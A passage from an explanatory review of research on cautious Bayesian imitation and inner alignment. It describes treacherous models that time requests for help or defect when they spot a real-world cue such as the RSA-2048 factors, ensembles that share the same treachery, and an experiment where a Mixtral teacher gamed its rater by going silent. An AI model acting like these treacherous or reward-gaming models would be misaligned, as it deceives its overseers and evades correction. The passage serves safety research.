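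Demski considered another problem more serious, one that would remain even if the set contained the true model. Treacherous models can determine when the imitator asks for help. They might cause a self-driving car to hand over control in the middle of an emergency, or trigger a request when the interruption itself would start a harmful chain of events. The human might also have to stay available indefinitely, because nobody can compute in advance how long the learning will take.

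Cohen replied that if a suddenly interrupted human would crash, an accurate imitator of that human would crash too, with or without a query. The designers could instead warn the driver a few seconds ahead and have the imitator copy an alert driver. He also argued that a query can communicate little, because a model that forces one by making a false prediction then loses its weight, and choosing which of a million steps to query on conveys only about 20 bits. Demski still regarded any channel under a hostile agent's control as unsafe. Given Cohen's estimate, it is hard to see how the message in a single query could cause a disaster, but the estimate is less relevant to emergencies, where the delay can cause the harm.

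Kosoy hoped to use infra-Bayesianism to replace the assumption of a true model. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research, Kosoy described it as a mathematical framework for reinforcement learning when no model matches the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of a sequence of bits whose odd-numbered bits are hard to predict. A Bayesian who treats those bits as fair coin flips is wrong if only a third of them are 1s. An infra-Bayesian can allow a range of frequencies that includes the true one. A hypothesis about Sally could likewise describe how she does business without specifying her opinion of butter.

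Christiano was unsure in 2021 whether this would work. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, later proved limits on how much reward such a learner loses compared with the best policy. Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, compared infra-Bayesian agents with standard ones. Both papers are about earning reward, and neither extends Cohen's theorem to a demonstrator whom no model fits. The absence of traps in the environment is one condition known to make infra-Bayesian learning possible, but Cohen designed the imitator for a world where some mistakes are permanent.

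### Harm without a false prediction

Even a true model with a large weight would not protect against the physical side effects of running a malign model. Demski cites row-hammer attacks, in which a program accesses computer memory in a pattern that changes data stored nearby. Kosoy thought the best available protection was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

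Cohen and Hutter think a subroutine is unlikely to discover such effects. Because engineers build computers so that ordinary calculations do not disturb the hardware, the subroutine would never have seen its actions change anything outside the calculation and would have no reason to try to change anything there. This argument is persuasive for a subroutine that knows only what it has learned from experience. But the simulated beings in Christiano's argument already suspect that someone is running them, so they would have a reason to look for such effects.

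## Whether the method can be computed and applied to neural networks

The imitator can protect against treacherous models only if a computer can run it. No computer can run it in the most general case, where the set of models contains every computer program. The imitator would need to compute the probability each program assigns to the demonstrator's next action, but some programs run forever without producing one, and no procedure can identify all such programs.

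Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by admitting only programs that run in linear time, meaning their running time grows at most in proportion to the length of the history they read. This makes the imitator computable, but running it would take more computing power than anyone has.

### The cost of running many models

With linear-time programs, the imitator can find its top set by going through the programs in order of length. Each extra bit halves a program's prior weight, so the search can stop at the length beyond which no program can weigh enough to qualify. A rough calculation shows how large the search would be even for an extremely simple demonstrator. Suppose she never acts at random and a 100-bit program, about the size of twelve letters of text, describes her perfectly. For a 99% chance that this program always stays in the top set, α has to be a hundred times smaller than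 the program's prior weight. The search then has to cover all programs of up to 206 bits, about 2 × 10⁶² of them.

Once it has the top set, the imitator may have to run as many as 1/α models at every step to compare their predictions. The travel-agency simulation had an unusual advantage because its twelve yes-or-no choices are independent of each other, unlike a real person's habits. Three weights for each choice, 36 numbers in all, describe the posterior over half a million models.

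In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano argued that running the models would take extra compute even if finding them were easy. Efficient learning algorithms probably run a single hypothesis most of the time. An imitator that has to run ε/δ hypotheses, where ε/δ is the ratio of the malign models' weight to the true model's, needs that many times as much compute for every prediction. A ratio of a thousand would already put it at a severe disadvantage against a competitor that runs one model, and Christiano feared the ratio would be far larger.

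Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm can consider several plausible hypotheses without running all of them. A treacherous model must do something like this itself, since it has to keep track of both its own situation and the world it is pretending to describe while remaining efficient. Christiano answered that such a model only has to consider a short list of hypotheses, which it may have deduced, whereas the imitator has to search broadly enough to find every serious candidate. Kosoy thought the imitator would only need to find the true model. If it finds a model that has itself found the true one, perhaps it can be made to find the true one too. That would be very useful against treacherous models, which must represent the demonstrator accurately to copy her. Kosoy found this principle plausible but did not know how to prove it.

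### Gradient descent finds one model

Developers train a neural network by starting with a random one and using gradient descent to make many small changes that improve its predictions. They don't weigh a large set of models against each other. Hubinger compared the outcome to the MAP model, the single model with the highest posterior weight. In the sales representative example, that is T, which had twice the weight of H. A learner that runs only T has no other model to compare it with when the outsider asks for the database, so it sends the database with probability 0.99. Hubinger called it "cold comfort" that a correct model exists somewhere in the space if the search doesn't find it.

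He did not expect more computing power to change this. He argued that however much developers have, a local search that improves one model will use it more efficiently than a global search that keeps track of every model.

Kosoy rejected the sharp contrast between gradient descent and Bayesian reasoning. She argued that any effective learning algorithm should approximate Bayesian reasoning, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data relative to some rich prior. In her view, researchers would still have to prove this for a particular algorithm and then modify the algorithm to ask for help when its confidence is low. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but he saw no reason why it should therefore have the error bounds that Cohen's proof relies on. He also thought it very difficult to turn a method that finds one model into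 one that finds the top *N*.

Cohen replied differently, arguing that no system can be generally intelligent if it finds the easiest model and stops there. Even understanding an ambiguous remark requires thinking of two things the speaker might mean. He therefore expected a capable network to consider many models of the world internally, including any that a human could think of. Hubinger answered that gradient descent only has to find an agent that does science, not do science itself.

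Cohen is probably right that capable networks consider alternatives, but this doesn't restore his guarantee. His algorithm compares the models from outside them, so a treacherous model cannot prevent the comparison. If a trained network makes the comparison internally and is itself treacherous, it can detect that an honest model would predict something else and still not request help.

In a later exchange with Demski, Cohen said that, if one accepts his theoretical solution, the inner alignment problem for neural networks reduces to extracting diverse models from a network. He hoped many neural network specialists would work on this, and thought ten hours of failed attempts would be far too few to give up on it. Demski replied that some people had spent much longer on the idea before concluding that it led nowhere. Cohen also suggested building on algorithms with proven error bounds, such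 as gated linear networks, which learn without the usual method of passing errors backwards through the layers. Hubinger doubted that these would help, though he admitted that he didn't understand them well.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

An obvious substitute for the top set is an ensemble, a group of networks that developers train separately on the same task. Kosoy suggested starting each network from different random values, or adding noise to gradient descent, so that training produces different networks. Kosoy also suggested training a second network to make the opposite prediction and seeing how much harder that is. If it is hardly any harder, the data don't determine the answer and the system should ask.

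Mikulik's worry about shared flaws applies here, since the networks have the same architecture and learn from the same data. Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and that the differences between them shrink as they get larger. This similarity matters for safety because the networks could all be treacherous at once. If each of ten networks has an independent 10% chance of being treacherous, all ten are treacherous in only one in ten billion cases. But if the treachery comes entirely from what the networks have in common, all ten are treacherous in 10% of cases, and training a hundred more would not help.

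Mikulik still felt safer with an ensemble than with a single model, and experiments support this for ordinary mistakes. Cohen and colleagues cite 2019 work by Menda and colleagues, in which an imitator became more robust by handing control to the demonstrator when, among other conditions, an ensemble disagreed enough. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, penalize disagreement instead of using it as a reason to ask. They train an ensemble on demonstrations and then train the imitator to avoid situations where the ensemble's predictions vary. They prove a bound on the imitator's losses that grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the bound for plain imitation grows with the square of that number.

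In these experiments, networks disagree because they were trained on too few examples of some situation. But a treacherous network may have learned accurately what the demonstrator would do. If the other networks in the ensemble have the same goal and would act on it at the same opportunity, there is no disagreement to detect.

### Training on artificial worlds

Kosoy also proposed training a single network to recognize when it should ask. The designers would generate a large number of artificial environments from a prior that favours simple ones, and the network would practise predicting in them. Because the designers made the environments, they know the true probability *q* of each outcome and can compare it with the network's prediction *p*. The reward for making a prediction is

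1 − (1 − *c*) × the largest value of (*p* + *d*)/(*q* + *d*) over all outcomes,

where *c* and *d* are small constants. Asking for help earns zero. With *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.001, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, so the network does better to predict than to ask when it is sure. If it gives a probability of 0.66 to something whose true probability is one in a million, it earns about −593. Kosoy thought this exact formula was probably not quite right, but that something similar might work.

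Hubinger objected that training a network on a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward. A deceptive network could do well in every artificial environment and betray its users later, when it detects a sign that it is in the real world. His example of such a sign was the factorization of RSA-2048, a large number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Designers who don't know the factors cannot put them into a training environment to see what the network does.

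Kosoy replied that the network could not recognize the real world, because it would have been trained only on artificial environments and, by the realizability assumption, the real world is one more draw from the same prior. Hubinger expected such a network to be uncompetitive, since useful systems need real data, and further training on real data would override whatever the network had learned from the artificial environments. He eventually accepted that the difficulty lay in the realizability assumption, and questioned whether anyone could apply it in practice.

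Kosoy estimated that testing in *n* environments reduces the probability of failure to about 1/*n*. But this is an average over the prior, so the real world could still be among the failures unless its prior weight is larger than about 1/*n*. If that weight is *p*, the designers would need more than about 1/*p* test environments, which is a large number when *p* is small.

### Getting beyond the demonstrator

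Even a computationally tractable imitator would be of limited use if it could do no more than the person it copies, as Shimi objected. In his slides, Cohen suggested iterated distillation and amplification as a way around this. A person works with several copies of an imitator as assistants, and a new imitator learns to copy what the whole team does. The person then works with copies of the new imitator, and so on.

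Shimi feared that each round would drift a little further from what the person wanted. Kosoy answered that extra rounds are like a longer period of imitation, so the designers can compensate with a smaller α, which has a limited downside. Cohen expected the bounds for successive rounds to chain together, but said they would "definitely grow".

Christiano had asked about this growth in a large tree of simulated humans who pass questions to one another. With *N* of them, imitation may have to be accurate enough that each one raises the probability of catastrophe by a factor of no more than 1 + 1/*N*. For a thousand simulated humans, a factor of 1.001 each gives a combined factor of at most about 2.7, while 1.01 each could give about 21,000. Cohen doubted that a looser requirement than Christiano's would be enough, and he has not proved that his imitator meets even the looser one.

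Kosoy noted that after enough rounds the team becomes too complex for any model to match exactly, so the realizability assumption fails even if it held at the start. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought amplification would probably fail because humans "have bad safety properties".

An imitator might also improve by learning the way its demonstrator does. Cohen's theory allows for this, because each model takes the whole history as input and the true model includes how the demonstrator changes with experience. This is harder to achieve with a neural network, which may learn from records of a chemist's work to do what she could do at the time without learning how she gets better over the following ten years.

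### Adding reinforcement learning

Developers have used another approach to exceed human performance. They first train the leading language models to predict text, much of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to train them to earn a reward. Cohen's original theorems don't cover this second stage because they compare an imitator with its demonstrator. Reinforcement learning also relies on trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* looks for conditions under which a learner that asks for help, instead of relying on trial and error, is guaranteed to avoid irreparable harm.

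To keep a model's behaviour from changing too much during reinforcement learning, developers commonly limit its KL divergence from the original predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this protection is weak if the predictor is an ordinary Bayesian imitator. For every model of the demonstrator, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then acts to maximize reward. If it takes *b* extra bits to describe the event and the new behaviour, the altered model has at least 2^(−*b*) times the weight of the original until the event happens.

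A share this small would rarely affect an imitator that acts on its average forecast. But an agent trained for reward can look for and exploit it. The agent can wait for the event and then follow a nearly optimal plan, with a total KL divergence of only about *b* bits, even if the demonstrator would never act that way. More data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening. The complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

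The paper also describes an experiment with Mixtral, a language model, as both a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning trained the teacher to get replies from the student that a second program would rate as positive. Over a whole conversation, the teacher could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program rated each empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction, with moderate success. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and judged the original teacher better than the 10-nat one in 84.7% of them and better than the 20-nat one in 88.7%.

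A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations stay silent like this even that often, so the original model probably overestimated its probability. The experiment supports their claim that reinforcement learning amplifies simple behaviour that a predictor has failed to rule out. However, the teacher did not wait for an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues say current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

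They fix this by measuring the divergence from the minimum probabilities that Cohen's cautious imitator uses. While the true model is in the top set, these minimums never exceed the demonstrator's own probabilities, so an agent that stays within a KL budget of the cautious imitator also stays within the same budget of the demonstrator. The agent may still find better plans than the demonstrator would, which partly answers Shimi, and they expect "decently-superhuman performance". When the top models disagree so much that no action fits the budget, the agent has to ask for help.

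How much protection this gives depends on the budget. With a budget of ten nats, an event that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the demonstrator can have a probability of one half under the agent. The only events excluded under every budget are those the demonstrator would never cause.

The remedy also does not reduce the computation the imitator needs. The authors say that how to approximate it tractably is an open question, and they knew of no leading language model trained along these lines. They think an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant part of the posterior.

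### Using the top set as a guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the top set to an agent that need not be an imitator. Its models are theories of the world, and each gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail blocks the action if the highest probability given by any theory in the top set is above some limit. If α is small enough compared with the true theory's prior weight, with high probability the guardrail never underestimates the risk. This guarantee requires the models to include a true theory of the world the agent acts in, so Cohen's argument that an imitator only has to be larger than its demonstrator no longer helps.

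One experiment tested the guardrail on an agent that repeatedly chooses between ten options with uncertain rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the episode. There are 1,024 possible theories of the rewards. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to zero prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories' estimates. All the theories start with equal weight, so the theorem guarantees 99% reliability only if α is below about one in 100,000, which is at the overcautious end of the range.

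A computer can easily check 1,024 theories, but Bengio and colleagues say that in general the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. They suggest amortized inference, in which a neural network is trained in advance to estimate the quantities the guardrail needs, so that it can respond quickly when the agent proposes an action. Since a complete theory of the world would be too large to work with, they would also like bounds that need only partial explanations, such as the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. They refer to Bengio's proposal for a cautious AI scientist as a way to handle safety rules written in ordinary language. It would learn to interpret such statements as formal variables and would consider several interpretations if the wording is ambiguous.

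The paper asks how to correct for errors in such a network and how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit them. Hubinger's objection also applies to the network. It would be a single model found by gradient descent, and the theorem about the top set would not rule out a network that estimates risks accurately until a false estimate serves a goal of its own.
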